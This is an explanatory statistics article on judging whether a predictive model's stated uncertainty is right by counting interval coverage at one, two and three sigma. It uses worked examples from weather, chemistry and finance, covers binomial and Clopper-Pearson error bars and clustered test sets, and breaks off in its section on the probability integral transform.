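# Interval coverage at one, two and three sigma as a test of whether a small predictive model knows its own uncertainty

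## What does it mean for a model to state its own uncertainty?

Many predictive models output a single number, such as tomorrow's temperature or the energy of a new molecule. Others add a second number, an estimate of how far off the first is likely to be. Suppose a weather model predicts 14 °C for noon tomorrow, with a standard deviation (sigma, or σ) of 2 °C. The interval within one sigma of the prediction is 12 to 16 °C, within two it is 10 to 18 °C, and within three it is 8 to 20 °C. If the sigma is right and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the temperature will fall inside the first interval on about 68% of such days, the second on about 95%, and the third on about 99.7%.

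One day's temperature is weak evidence about whether the stated sigma is right. A reading of 17 °C tomorrow would be unremarkable whether sigma was 2 °C or 4 °C. In a coverage test, the forecaster counts how often the temperature fell inside each interval over several hundred days and compares those frequencies with the percentages above.

### Intervals and coverage

The numbers 14 and 2 are shorthand for a *predictive distribution*, which assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes, given the input for that case and the training data. Two numbers fully determine a normal distribution. The first is its centre μ, which serves as the prediction, and the second is the *predictive sigma* σ, the standard deviation the model gives for its error on that particular prediction. Sigma can vary from case to case, so it may be 2 °C for tomorrow and 4 °C for Friday. The *sigma level* k is the number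 of predictive sigmas an interval extends on each side of the centre, from μ − kσ to μ + kσ. Measurement specialists call k the "coverage factor", and NIST's *Expanded Uncertainty*, part of a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets it at 2 by convention.

The share of outcomes that an interval should contain follows from the shape of the curve. Take the true value y, subtract the prediction and divide by the predictive sigma. The result, z = (y − μ)/σ, is the standardised error, and y lies inside the interval exactly when z lies between −k and k. If the predictive distribution is right, z follows the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(k) stand for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below k. The curve is symmetric, so Φ(−k) equals 1 − Φ(k), and therefore

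P(−k ≤ z ≤ k) = Φ(k) − Φ(−k) = 2Φ(k) − 1.

At k = 2, for example, Φ(2) is 0.97725 and the formula gives 0.9545. The result doesn't depend on μ or σ, so the test is practical because days with very different sigmas can go into one count.

| Sigma level k | Interval for 14 °C with sigma 2 °C | Nominal coverage | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 to 16 °C | 68.27% | about 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 10 to 18 °C | 95.45% | about 1 in 22 |
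| 3 | 8 to 20 °C | 99.73% | about 1 in 370 |

*Nominal coverage* is the share of true values an interval is supposed to contain, and *empirical coverage* is the share it contains on test data. The nominal figures in the table assume a normal distribution. For a distribution of unknown shape, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 75% within two standard deviations, 89% within three, and nothing within one. NIST warns that matching a value of k to an exact percentage is difficult in practice because it requires detailed knowledge of the distributions involved.

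A model is *overconfident* when its empirical coverage falls below nominal coverage, which means its intervals are too narrow for the errors it makes. It is *underconfident* when empirical coverage exceeds nominal coverage. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) uses the terms in this sense.

Weather forecasting has real examples of both. In *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, Lakatos (2026) studied 48-hour temperature forecasts for stations in Germany, starting from an ensemble of 50 parallel forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Sorted from lowest to highest, 50 forecasts create 51 intervals where the true temperature can fall, including the two open-ended ones. If the truth behaved like one more member of the ensemble, it would be equally likely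 to fall in each interval, and would lie between the lowest and highest forecasts in 49 cases out of 51, or 96.08%. At the stations that also supplied the training data, it did so in only 58.1% of cases, which means the raw ensemble was badly overconfident.

Lakatos then applied a standard statistical correction, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which converts the ensemble's mean f̄ and standard deviation S into a normal predictive distribution:

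μ = a + b²f̄ and σ = c² + d²S.

Only the four parameters a, b, c and d come from past data. In the version that shares one set of parameters among all stations, the 96.08% intervals contained 95.3% of the temperatures. They averaged 7.3 °C wide, compared with 3.0 °C for the raw ensemble. A 96.08% normal interval extends about 2.06 sigmas on each side of the mean, so the typical predictive sigma was roughly 1.8 °C, close to the one in the opening example. Coverage was slightly too high, between 97.5% and 98.3%, for three EMOS variants that could select from a much longer list of weather variables.

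Two models with nearly the same coverage can differ in usefulness. A neural network in the same comparison, using the longer list, covered 95.5% of the temperatures with intervals only 5.9 °C wide on average. Coverage does not measure how narrow the intervals are, which statisticians call *sharpness*.

### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

All the intervals so far are prediction intervals, which are easy to mistake for confidence intervals because they look the same on a chart. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) distinguishes the two by what they are meant to contain. A prediction interval is meant to contain a future value, which is still random at the time of the forecast, while a confidence interval is meant to contain a fixed but unknown quantity, such as a long-run average.

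A prediction interval can be much wider than a confidence interval. Suppose the noon temperature averaged 14 °C over 100 past days with conditions like tomorrow's, with a standard deviation of 2 °C (treated as known for simplicity). The uncertainty of the average is 2/√100, or 0.2 °C, so a 95% confidence interval for the long-run average runs from about 13.6 to 14.4 °C. Tomorrow's temperature will also vary around that average, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) used for the prediction is therefore 4 for this scatter plus 0.04 for the uncertain average, which gives a 95% prediction interval from about 10.1 to 17.9 °C. With 10,000 past days, the confidence interval would shrink to a tenth of its width, while the prediction interval would barely change.

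The confidence interval is sound for its own purpose, but it contains only about 16% of individual days, so scoring it against them would make it look severely overconfident.

Trained readers make the same mistake. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues) reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw only the precision of an estimated effect, without the spread of individual outcomes, could overestimate the effect significantly. Those who saw both answered more accurately. An earlier experiment, in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), compared 95% confidence intervals, which show the precision of the estimate, with 95% prediction intervals, which show the spread of outcomes. People who saw confidence intervals overestimated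 a treatment's effect, and would pay more for the treatment, relative to people who saw prediction intervals.

Haußmann and colleagues concentrate on prediction intervals because they are easier to test than intervals for a model's parameters. The outcome can eventually be observed, so anyone can check whether it fell inside the interval, but a parameter's true value usually remains unknown.

### Noise uncertainty and model uncertainty

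A predictive sigma of 2 °C can arise for two reasons. The weather may be so erratic that even an excellent model would miss by about that much, or the model may have seen too few similar days to settle on a prediction. The first is *noise uncertainty*, the spread in outcomes that would remain if the best model of the given kind were known exactly. The second is *model uncertainty*, which comes from limited data or an imperfect model, so more data or a better model could reduce it. The technical names are aleatoric and epistemic, which *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) translates as "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge".

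The phrase "of the given kind" matters because, in most practical problems, what counts as noise depends on the type of model. Haußmann and colleagues use the example of a die roll, which is random for a model that tracks only the faces but in principle predictable for one that tracks the die's exact motion. Quantum events such as radioactive decay are the exception, since under standard quantum mechanics no richer model would remove their randomness.

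A standard identity, the law of total variance, combines the two kinds. Let θ stand for the model's unknown parameters, E for an average over their plausible values and Var for a variance. For a given input,

Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ]).

The first term, the noise part, is the average spread that the plausible models assign to the outcome. The second term, the model part, is the spread among the models' predictions.

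Suppose past data leave two models of tomorrow's temperature equally plausible. One predicts 13 °C with a variance of 2, and the other predicts 15 °C with a variance of 4. The average variance is 3. Each prediction lies 1 °C from their mean of 14 °C, so the variance between them is 1. The total variance is therefore 4, and the predictive sigma is its square root, 2 °C. A forecaster who left out the disagreement between the models would report a sigma of √3, or 1.73 °C. If the combined distribution is close to normal, that forecaster's intervals at one, two and three sigma would contain about 61%, 92% and 99% of outcomes instead of 68%, 95% and 99.7%.

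Researchers often apply the same sum to an ensemble of neural networks, treating each network as one plausible model. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) does this for networks that predict the energies of atomic structures. It uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as operational labels for the two terms, without assuming that each term isolates a distinct source of uncertainty.

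That caution seems justified, because definitions of epistemic uncertainty still vary substantially across the literature, according to *Position* (2026), a review of how researchers represent uncertainty. The two kinds also interact. *Position* (2025), a separate paper on language-model agents, cites an analysis in which even a linear model's prediction interval does not split cleanly into a noise part and an estimation part. The 100-day example above suggests why. The extra variance of 0.04 from limited data was the noise variance divided by 100, so noisier weather would have raised both terms.

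Collecting more data does not always reduce model uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data come from input 0, where the outcomes are fair coin flips. At input 1, the outcome equals a hidden bit that a single coin flip fixed in advance. One observation at input 1 would reveal the bit, so the uncertainty there is ignorance rather than noise, but no amount of data from input 0 can reduce it.

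Young also trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisier version of this problem. The true model uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats throughout training (a fair coin flip carries 0.693 nats of information). But the networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats, because they all converged on the same hedged forecast. So agreement among models is weak evidence that they have learned the answer.

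### Small models and the meaning of the test

A model can be small because it has few parameters or because it has few training examples. The version of EMOS that shares its parameters among all stations is small only in the first sense, with four parameters fitted to about 2,000 examples from 30 days of records at 69 stations. A network with a million weights trained on 40 patients' records is small in the second sense.

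Having few examples and having few parameters also affect the predictive sigma differently. With few examples, the parameter estimates are uncertain, and a forecaster who ignores this will report a sigma that is too small. Chatfield judges that this effect is usually minor next to doubts about the form of the model, but that it can matter below about 50 observations, especially for models with many parameters. Having few parameters does not consistently make sigma too small or too large. In one experiment in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (2025), networks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden neurons and normal predictive distributions were underconfident. They all exceeded a 90% coverage target, largely because their intervals were excessively wide.

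A model passes a coverage test if about 95% of outcomes fall inside its two-sigma intervals and the expected shares fall inside its one- and three-sigma intervals. People who want a model that "knows what it does not know" usually also want it to give wide intervals to the cases it is likely to get wrong and narrow ones to the rest.

A model's intervals can contain the right share of outcomes even if the model can't recognise which cases are uncertain. A weather model that gave every day of the year a sigma of 2 °C might reach 95% coverage at two sigma overall and still miss far too often on stormy days. Its marginal coverage, averaged over all cases, would be correct, but its conditional coverage, among cases of a given kind, would not. Haußmann and colleagues add that a model of the wrong form can also have correct coverage. In Young's more extreme example of a hidden bit, a forecast of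 50% for each value passes every calibration check, even though a single observation from the right place would have made the value certain. This raises the question of how far correct coverage at one, two and three sigma is evidence that a small model can recognise its own uncertain cases.

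## How is coverage at fixed sigma levels measured?

Measuring coverage is mostly counting, but with a few hundred test cases, chance can move the result by several percentage points. A coverage figure therefore needs a margin of error, which depends on the sigma level, the number of test cases and whether the cases are independent.

### The counting procedure

The tester first sets aside data that was not used in training. A model's errors tend to be smaller on the cases it was trained on than on new ones, so coverage measured on training data would look too good. For the same reason, the test data excludes any calibration set, the labelled data that some methods use to correct intervals after training.

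For each test case, the tester computes the standardised error z. If the model predicts 14 °C with a sigma of 2 °C and the temperature reaches 17 °C, z is (17 − 14)/2, or 1.5. That case is a miss at one sigma and a hit at two and three. If the model predicts 9 °C with a sigma of 1 °C and the temperature is 6.5 °C, z is −2.5, which is a hit only at three sigma. Over n test cases, the empirical coverage at sigma level k is

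coverage(k) = (number of cases with |z| ≤ k) / n.

The tester then compares the three results with their nominal values.

Machine-learning papers usually call empirical coverage the prediction interval coverage probability, or PICP. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026), from a European measurement-science project on optical pulse sensors, singles out one and two sigma as levels at which to compute it. Some models output percentiles instead of a sigma. For those, *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses the range between the 15.87th and 84.13th percentiles as the one-sigma interval, because in a normal distribution those percentiles lie one sigma below and above the mean.

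The "true" values in a test set may be uncertain too. If the thermometer has a standard error of 1 °C, the difference between its reading and the prediction varies more than the prediction error alone. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (Pernot, 2022) adds the two variances, so a sigma of 2 °C becomes √(4 + 1), or 2.24 °C. Adding them would be a mistake if the model had learned its sigma from the same thermometer's readings, because that sigma would already include the thermometer's error.

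### How far coverage varies by chance

Each test case is either a hit or a miss. If the true probability of a hit is p, the result of one case has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent cases has a variance n times smaller. The standard error of the empirical coverage is the square root of that:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The tester sets p to the nominal coverage to check whether that coverage could be right. Suppose a model has 400 test cases, and the true value falls within one sigma in 252 of them, within two sigma in 368 and within three sigma in 393.

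| Sigma level | Hits | Empirical coverage | Nominal coverage | Standard error | Misses | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 | 63.0% | 68.27% | 2.3 points | 148 | 126.9 |
| 2 | 368 | 92.0% | 95.45% | 1.0 points | 32 | 18.2 |
| 3 | 393 | 98.25% | 99.73% | 0.26 points | 7 | 1.08 |

All three figures are too low. The shortfall shrinks from 5.3 percentage points at one sigma to 1.5 at three, but measured in standard errors it grows, from 2.3 at one sigma to 3.3 at two and 5.7 at three.

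The last of these figures makes the result look less likely than it is. On a normal curve, a result 5.7 standard errors too low has a probability of less than 1 in 100 million. But the normal curve poorly describes a count that averages about 1, since such a count can't fall below zero and sometimes runs well above its average. The binomial distribution gives the exact probability of each count. If the model's sigmas are right, the chance of seven or more misses at three sigma is about 1 in 7,800. The chance is about 1 in 600 for 32 or more misses at two sigma, and about 1 in 70 for 148 or more at one sigma.

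The seven points beyond three sigma are therefore still the table's strongest evidence of overconfidence. But the three results overlap, because a point beyond three sigma also counts as a miss at one and two sigma, so multiplying their probabilities would overstate the evidence against the model.

### Confidence intervals for the coverage itself

A tester can also calculate the range of true coverages consistent with the count. The textbook method takes the empirical coverage plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using the empirical coverage for p. This method fails near 100%. With one miss in 400 cases, it gives a range from 99.3% to 100.2%, even though coverage cannot exceed 100%. With no misses, the standard error is zero, so the range shrinks to the single value 100%.

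That second failure matters at three sigma because a model with perfect sigmas has no misses in about 34% of 400-point tests (0.9973^400 ≈ 0.34). In each of those tests, the textbook interval would exclude 99.73% and count against a perfect model. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a milder version of the problem in simulated tests of language models, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions per test, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

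A Clopper–Pearson interval avoids these failures by using the binomial distribution directly. The lower end of a 95% interval is the true coverage at which this many hits or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the true coverage at which this many hits or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For s hits in n cases,

lower = B(0.025; s, n − s + 1) and upper = B(0.975; s + 1, n − s),

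where B(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q. If every case is a hit, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to 0.025^(1/n). For 400 hits in 400 cases, that gives 99.1% to 100%, which rightly includes 99.73%.

In the worked example, the intervals run from 58.1% to 67.7% at one sigma, from 88.9% to 94.5% at two and from 96.4% to 99.3% at three. All three exclude the nominal coverage. The three-sigma interval extends 1.8 points below the observed 98.25% and 1.0 above it. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals because simpler ones contain the true value too rarely near 0% and 100%. It keeps the asymmetry because averaging the two distances would shift the interval.

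Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level, but they are often wider than necessary. For that reason Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well on small samples, or a Bayesian interval. Pernot considers Clopper–Pearson and two alternatives reasonable, and reports that experts disagree on the best method but agree in rejecting the textbook one. At three sigma, where a handful of misses decides the result, the more conservative Clopper–Pearson interval seems worth the extra width.

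In *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, Pernot (2022) passes a model if its nominal coverage lies within the 95% confidence interval around its empirical coverage. One of the paper's examples uses predictions of zero-point energy, the energy a molecule retains at absolute zero. Two other chemists had published 95% prediction intervals for 99 molecules, and Pernot found that the intervals contained 92% of the reference values, with an uncertainty of 3 percentage points. That isn't significantly different from 95%, so the intervals passed.

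The model's pass was weak evidence that its sigmas are right, because the test had only 99 cases. With 91 hits, the Clopper–Pearson interval for coverage runs from 84.7% to 96.4%, so the true miss rate could have been three times the intended 5%.

In very large tests, even a trivial gap between measured and nominal coverage becomes statistically significant. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, therefore accepts a model if the confidence interval around its coverage overlaps the range from 94.5% to 95.5%. The half-point allowance is about the largest coverage error caused by using the normal curve's multiplier, 1.96, when prediction errors are moderately heavy-tailed.

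### How many test cases are enough?

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real fault, and researchers often aim for 80%. Pernot calculates that a test with that power needs about 200 cases to distinguish a coverage of 90% from a target of 95%, and more than 2,000 to detect a gap of one percentage point from the same target. A test set of 400 is therefore large enough to detect a five-point gap at two sigma, but too small to detect a one-point gap reliably.

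The test is much weaker at three sigma. A perfect model would average 1.08 misses in 400 cases, so zero misses is unremarkable, and no result on 400 cases can show that three-sigma intervals are too wide. The test set needs about 1,100 cases for a perfect model to have a 95% chance of at least one miss.

Overconfidence is easier to detect at three sigma, but only if it is severe. With 400 cases, the Clopper–Pearson interval excludes 99.73% once there are four misses. The true miss rate must be about 1.4%, five times the nominal rate, for 80% of tests to reach that count. If the errors are normal, a predictive sigma that is 18% too small in every case would produce this rate. The two-sigma count would detect the same fault in about 99% of tests.

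Measuring the three-sigma miss rate precisely takes far more data. At the nominal rate, 37,000 cases produce about 100 misses, with a standard error of about 10, or 10%. Few small models have test sets that large, so for most of them a three-sigma count can reveal a serious fault but can't confirm that coverage is 99.73%.

Banks have the same difficulty with "value at risk", a loss that should be exceeded on only 1% of trading days, for example. Regulators have them count the misses, the days when the actual loss was larger. The official check, described in *Volatility Sensitive Bayesian Estimation of Portfolio VaR and CVaR* (2022), is a binomial test over about 250 trading days, with amber and red grades for banks with too many misses. At the 1% level, a correct estimate would produce 2.5 misses a year on average. In simulations, *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) found that such tests had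 high power at this level only with samples of 1,000 or 2,000 days, and only for the distribution with the longest tail of large losses.

### Repeated measurements of one patient or machine

The standard error formula assumes that test cases are independent. Many test sets contain repeated measurements of the same patient or machine, which are usually not independent. If a model's sigma is too small for one patient, its intervals will probably miss that patient's values repeatedly, and each further miss adds little information. Only the hit-or-miss outcomes need to be independent, so two blood pressure readings can be very similar without making the test less informative, provided that a miss on one doesn't make a miss on the other more likely.

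Statisticians summarise the loss of information as a design effect,

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of measurements per patient and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same patient. Dividing the number of measurements by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* applies the formula to a trial of electrode placement with about ten electrodes per patient and an estimated ρ of 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, which raises the required sample from 32 electrodes per group to 90.

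If the 400 cases in the worked example were ten measurements from each of 40 patients, with the same ρ, the effective sample size would be about 143 and every standard error would be 1.67 times larger. The shortfall would drop from 2.3 standard errors to 1.4 at one sigma, and from 3.3 to 2.0 at two sigma. At three sigma, all seven misses might come from one patient, in which case they would be evidence almost entirely about that patient.

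Real test sets can be much more clustered than this. Bench and colleagues tested models that estimate blood pressure from ten-second pulse recordings. One of their test sets has 57,600 recordings from only 144 patients, 400 from each. If the recordings were independent, the standard error at two sigma would be 0.09 points. If each patient's results were all hits or all misses, the effective sample size would be 144 and the standard error would be 1.7 points. The actual standard error lies between these values and depends on ρ, but even a ρ of 0.1 would make it about 0.56 points.

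A tester doesn't have to guess ρ, because the test results themselves show how strongly misses cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for language-model tests that works equally well for coverage. Score each case s = 1 for a hit and s = 0 for a miss, and let s̄ be the average score. Then

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different cases from the same cluster. If misses tend to occur together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. On three sets of questions with natural clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text, Miller found clustered standard errors 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones. A ratio of 3.05 means that the questions carried about as much information as a ninth of their number would have if they had been independent.

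The formula needs a reasonable number of clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave reliable intervals on small datasets. The bootstrap is another option, and estimates the margin of error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, draws whole clusters instead of single cases, so each sample keeps the correlations within clusters.

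Misses can also cluster in time, as they would if a weather model's sigma were too small during storms. Finance has a standard check for this too. *Bayesian Analysis of Value-at-Risk with Product Partition Models* (2008) uses Kupiec's test, which compares the number of misses with the expected number, and Christoffersen's extension, which also checks whether a miss on one day depends on whether there was a miss the day before.

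### Random seeds and data splits

Training also involves chance. A neural network usually starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and a different seed leads to somewhat different predictions and sigmas. The split of the data into training and test sets is usually random too.

The choice of split tends to matter more. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that in deep learning, changing the split causes much more variation in measured performance than changing the initial weights. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion for simple neural networks and two decision-tree methods in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*. Both studies measured predictive performance, so they are only indirect evidence about coverage. But a new split changes which cases are in the test set, and with a few hundred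 cases, that alone moves two-sigma coverage by about a percentage point.

Training a model with five seeds and scoring each version on the same 400 cases gives 2,000 standardised errors but still only 400 test cases. Averaging the five coverage figures reduces the variation due to training but not the sampling error from the choice of test cases. Treating all 2,000 results as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. Repeating the training and scoring on several random splits captures both kinds of variation, though the results are not fully independent because the splits reuse the same data.

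The data split also determines which patients a coverage figure applies to. Bench and colleagues used two versions of their blood pressure data. In one, the same 1,293 patients appear in both the training and test sets, so coverage applies to new recordings from patients the model was trained on. In the other, the 144 test patients appear only in the test set, so coverage applies to new patients, which is usually what a clinic needs.

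### What to report

A coverage result is hard to interpret without the exact sigma levels and their targets. "Two sigma" can mean a multiplier of 2 with a target of 95.45%, or, as in Pernot's 2024 paper, a multiplier of 1.96 with a target of 95%. The difference is negligible on 400 cases but not on 50,000. Some authors, including Bench and colleagues, divide coverage by its target, making the ideal value 1. Giving the raw counts, such as 393 hits in 400, lets readers convert between these conventions and compute their own intervals for the coverage.

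Each coverage figure should also have a confidence interval and a description of how it was calculated. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist under which authors should state which sources of variation their error bars include, such as the data split or the initial weights. For coverage, that means giving the number of seeds and splits and stating whether the interval reflects the choice of test cases, the randomness of training or both. If the data contain repeated measurements, the report should include the number of patients or machines as well as the number of cases, and specify whether the split was by patient or by measurement.

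A report of coverage should also give the average width of the intervals. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) points out that a model can reach any coverage target with wide enough intervals. Width is especially informative when coverage reaches 100%. If all 400 cases fall within their two-sigma intervals, coverage is the same whether the sigmas are three times too large or thirty. Pernot suggests dividing the average width of the 95% prediction intervals by the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of the actual errors.

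## What do the three coverage figures reveal together?

Comparing coverage at one, two and three sigma helps to tell apart different faults in a model's intervals. Low coverage at two sigma may mean that the sigma is too small, or that the predictions are too high or too low on average. Coverage can also be right at two sigma but wrong at one and three if the errors don't follow a normal distribution.

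### Three faults and their patterns

If a weather model predicts a sigma of 1 °C when its errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C, an interval of k predicted sigmas extends only k/2 true standard deviations on each side, so its coverage is 2Φ(k/2) − 1. The model's two-sigma interval extends one true standard deviation on each side and contains 68.3% of outcomes.

If the sigma is right but every prediction is one sigma too low, the standardised error z has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 instead of 0. The outcome falls inside the k-sigma interval when z is between −k and k, so the standard normal variable z − 1 must be between −k − 1 and k − 1. Coverage is therefore Φ(k − 1) − Φ(−k − 1).

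A third model has the right sigma and no bias, but its errors have heavy tails, so very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Statisticians often describe such errors with Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom, ν, fall and approach those of the normal distribution as ν grows. With ν = 3 the variance is 3, so dividing the variable by √3 gives a variance of 1 and a density of 2/(π(1 + z²)²). Integrating that density from −k to k gives the coverage in the last row.

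| Fault | Coverage at sigma level k | 1σ | 2σ | 3σ | Implied sigma ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2Φ(k) − 1 | 68.27% | 95.45% | 99.73% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Sigma half the right size | 2Φ(k/2) − 1 | 38.3% | 68.3% | 86.6% | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Predictions shifted by one sigma | Φ(k − 1) − Φ(−k − 1) | 47.7% | 84.0% | 97.7% | 0.64, 0.70, 0.76 |
| Heavy tails (ν = 3), right variance | (2/π)[k/(1 + k²) + arctan k] | 81.8% | 95.9% | 98.6% | 1.34, 1.02, 0.82 |

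The last column converts each coverage c at k sigma into the ratio Φ⁻¹((1 + c)/2)/k, which makes the patterns easier to compare. This ratio is the stated sigma divided by the standard deviation that centred, normal errors would need to produce the same coverage. If the only fault is the size of sigma, the ratio is the same at every level. With heavy tails, it is above 1 at one sigma and below 1 at three sigma.

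The heavy-tailed model would pass a test at two sigma alone, because its coverage there is within half a percentage point of nominal. But at three sigma it misses 1.4% of the time, five times as often as it should. Its coverage at one sigma is too high because a few huge errors account for much of the variance, so most of the other errors must be smaller than they would be under a normal distribution.

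In the earlier example of 400 test cases, coverage was 63.0%, 92.0% and 98.25%, which gives ratios of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.79. The confidence intervals around those figures are wide enough that any single ratio from 0.81 to 0.90 fits all three. The simplest explanation is therefore that sigma is 10% to 19% too small, although mildly heavy tails could contribute.

Coverage is much worse at distinguishing shifted predictions from a sigma that is too small. A sigma at 71% of its proper size gives coverage of 52.0%, 84.3% and 96.6%, never more than about four points from the row for shifted predictions. Counting the misses on each side of the interval distinguishes the two errors. The misses split evenly when sigma is too small, but when every prediction is one sigma too low, 15.9% of outcomes lie above the two-sigma interval and only 0.1% below it.

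### Where heavy tails come from

Errors can have heavy tails overall even if they are normally distributed on each kind of day. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C on the 90% of days that are calm and 4.5 °C on the 10% that are stormy. The average variance is 0.9 × 2.25 + 0.1 × 20.25, or 4.05, so a model that outputs a sigma of 2 °C every day is almost exactly right overall. Its coverage is 77.0% at one sigma, 95.6% at two and 98.2% at three. The two-sigma figure nearly matches the value for a normal distribution, and the other two show the same pattern as the heavy-tailed model in the table.

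*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) describes the general case, in which normal errors whose variance follows an inverse gamma distribution together follow Student's t distribution exactly. If a model's sigma tracked the changing variance, its standardised errors would still be normal, because each error would be divided by its own standard deviation. Heavy tails are therefore a concern only in the standardised errors, where they suggest that sigma misses some of the variation or that the errors are not normal to begin with.

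Heavy tails seem to be common. Pernot fitted Student's t to the standardised errors in nine published sets of machine-learning predictions of physical and chemical properties. The best-fitting number of degrees of freedom, ν, was below 5 in five of the sets, even though other researchers had already calibrated all the uncertainties.

In a later paper, Pernot looked at 33 sets of predictions of materials properties from random forests, which average many decision trees. At one sigma, coverage was above target in all 33. Pernot judged ten of the sets too heavy-tailed to test at two sigma, and 18 of the other 23 passed. The five failures were slight, with coverage no higher than 97%.

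Pernot gives this stability as a reason to test at two sigma. The half-point allowance described earlier covers any Student's t with ν above 3 and the right variance, so the tester doesn't need to know the shape of the error distribution. But for the same reason, a pass at two sigma doesn't show what that shape is. Haußmann and colleagues point out that coverage can be correct at one level and wrong at others.

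### What sigma guarantees without a normal distribution

With no assumption about the shape of the errors, sigma guarantees only the minimum coverage set by Chebyshev's inequality, which follows from a short argument. If sigma is right and the predictions are unbiased, the average of z² is 1. Every miss at sigma level k has a z² above k². If a share m of the cases are misses, they contribute at least mk² to the average, so m can't exceed 1/k². Coverage is therefore at least

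1 − 1/k²,

which is 0 at one sigma, 75% at two and 88.9% at three.

These floors are low because they allow for very odd distributions. For example, a model could be exactly right three quarters of the time and wrong by just over two sigma the rest of the time. Its average z² would be about 1, but its two-sigma coverage would be only 75%. The floor is higher for distributions with a single peak, which must have at least 95.1% of outcomes within three sigma.

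The figures 68.27%, 95.45% and 99.73% are therefore the wrong target for a model that is meant only to estimate its standard deviation correctly. The heavy-tailed model in the table has the right standard deviation, yet its one-sigma coverage is 13.6 points above the normal figure. For errors of that shape, intervals would have to extend 0.69, 1.91 and 5.32 sigmas, instead of 1, 2 and 3, to match the normal coverage figures. A user who relied on the three-sigma interval as a safety limit would be misled more than one who relied on the two-sigma interval, because five times as many outcomes as expected would fall outside the three-sigma interval.

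A tester can check the standard deviation directly by averaging z² over the test cases and comparing the result with 1. This doesn't assume normality, but heavy tails make it unreliable. A single 20-sigma error among 400 cases adds 1 to the average, enough to double it, but changes coverage by only a quarter of a percentage point. Pernot considered 16 of the 33 materials datasets unsuitable for testing with the average of z², compared with ten for two-sigma coverage.

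### Histograms and calibration curves

A histogram of the standardised errors, which physicists call *pulls*, is the simplest way to see more than the three coverage figures show. If the predictive distributions are normal and correct, the histogram follows the standard normal curve. If sigma is half the right size, the histogram is twice as wide, and if the predictions are shifted, its centre moves away from zero. Heavy tails produce a tall, narrow peak and too many values far from the centre. For the heavy-tailed model in the table, the density at zero is 0.64, compared with 0.40 for the standard normal.

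A histogram also shows which side the errors fall on and how far out the worst ones are. In three-sigma coverage, errors of 3.1 sigma and 30 sigma count equally as misses. The histogram's main weakness is that its appearance depends on bin width, especially in the tails, where each bin holds few cases.

A *calibration curve* extends the coverage test to every level. For each nominal coverage p, the tester multiplies sigma by Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2) to get the interval's half-width, measures the empirical coverage and plots it against p. A correct model's curve follows the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

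The curve for the heavy-tailed model starts above the diagonal, with 67.3% of outcomes inside the 50% interval. It crosses at a nominal coverage of about 96.4%, or 2.1 sigma, and then stays below. A two-sigma test shows little error because it falls close to that crossing. The one-sigma test shows coverage above nominal, and the three-sigma test shows coverage below it.

Calibration curves normally use intervals centred on the prediction, so they can't show whether the misses lie above or below it. An ordinary plot also squeezes two and three sigma into the last 5% of the axis, where even a fivefold excess of misses at three sigma is hard to see.

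### The probability integral transform

The *probability integral transform*, or PIT, replaces each outcome y with u = F(y), the probability that the model gave to values up to y. For a temperature 1.5 sigma above the mean of a normal predictive distribution, u is Φ(1.5), or 0.933.

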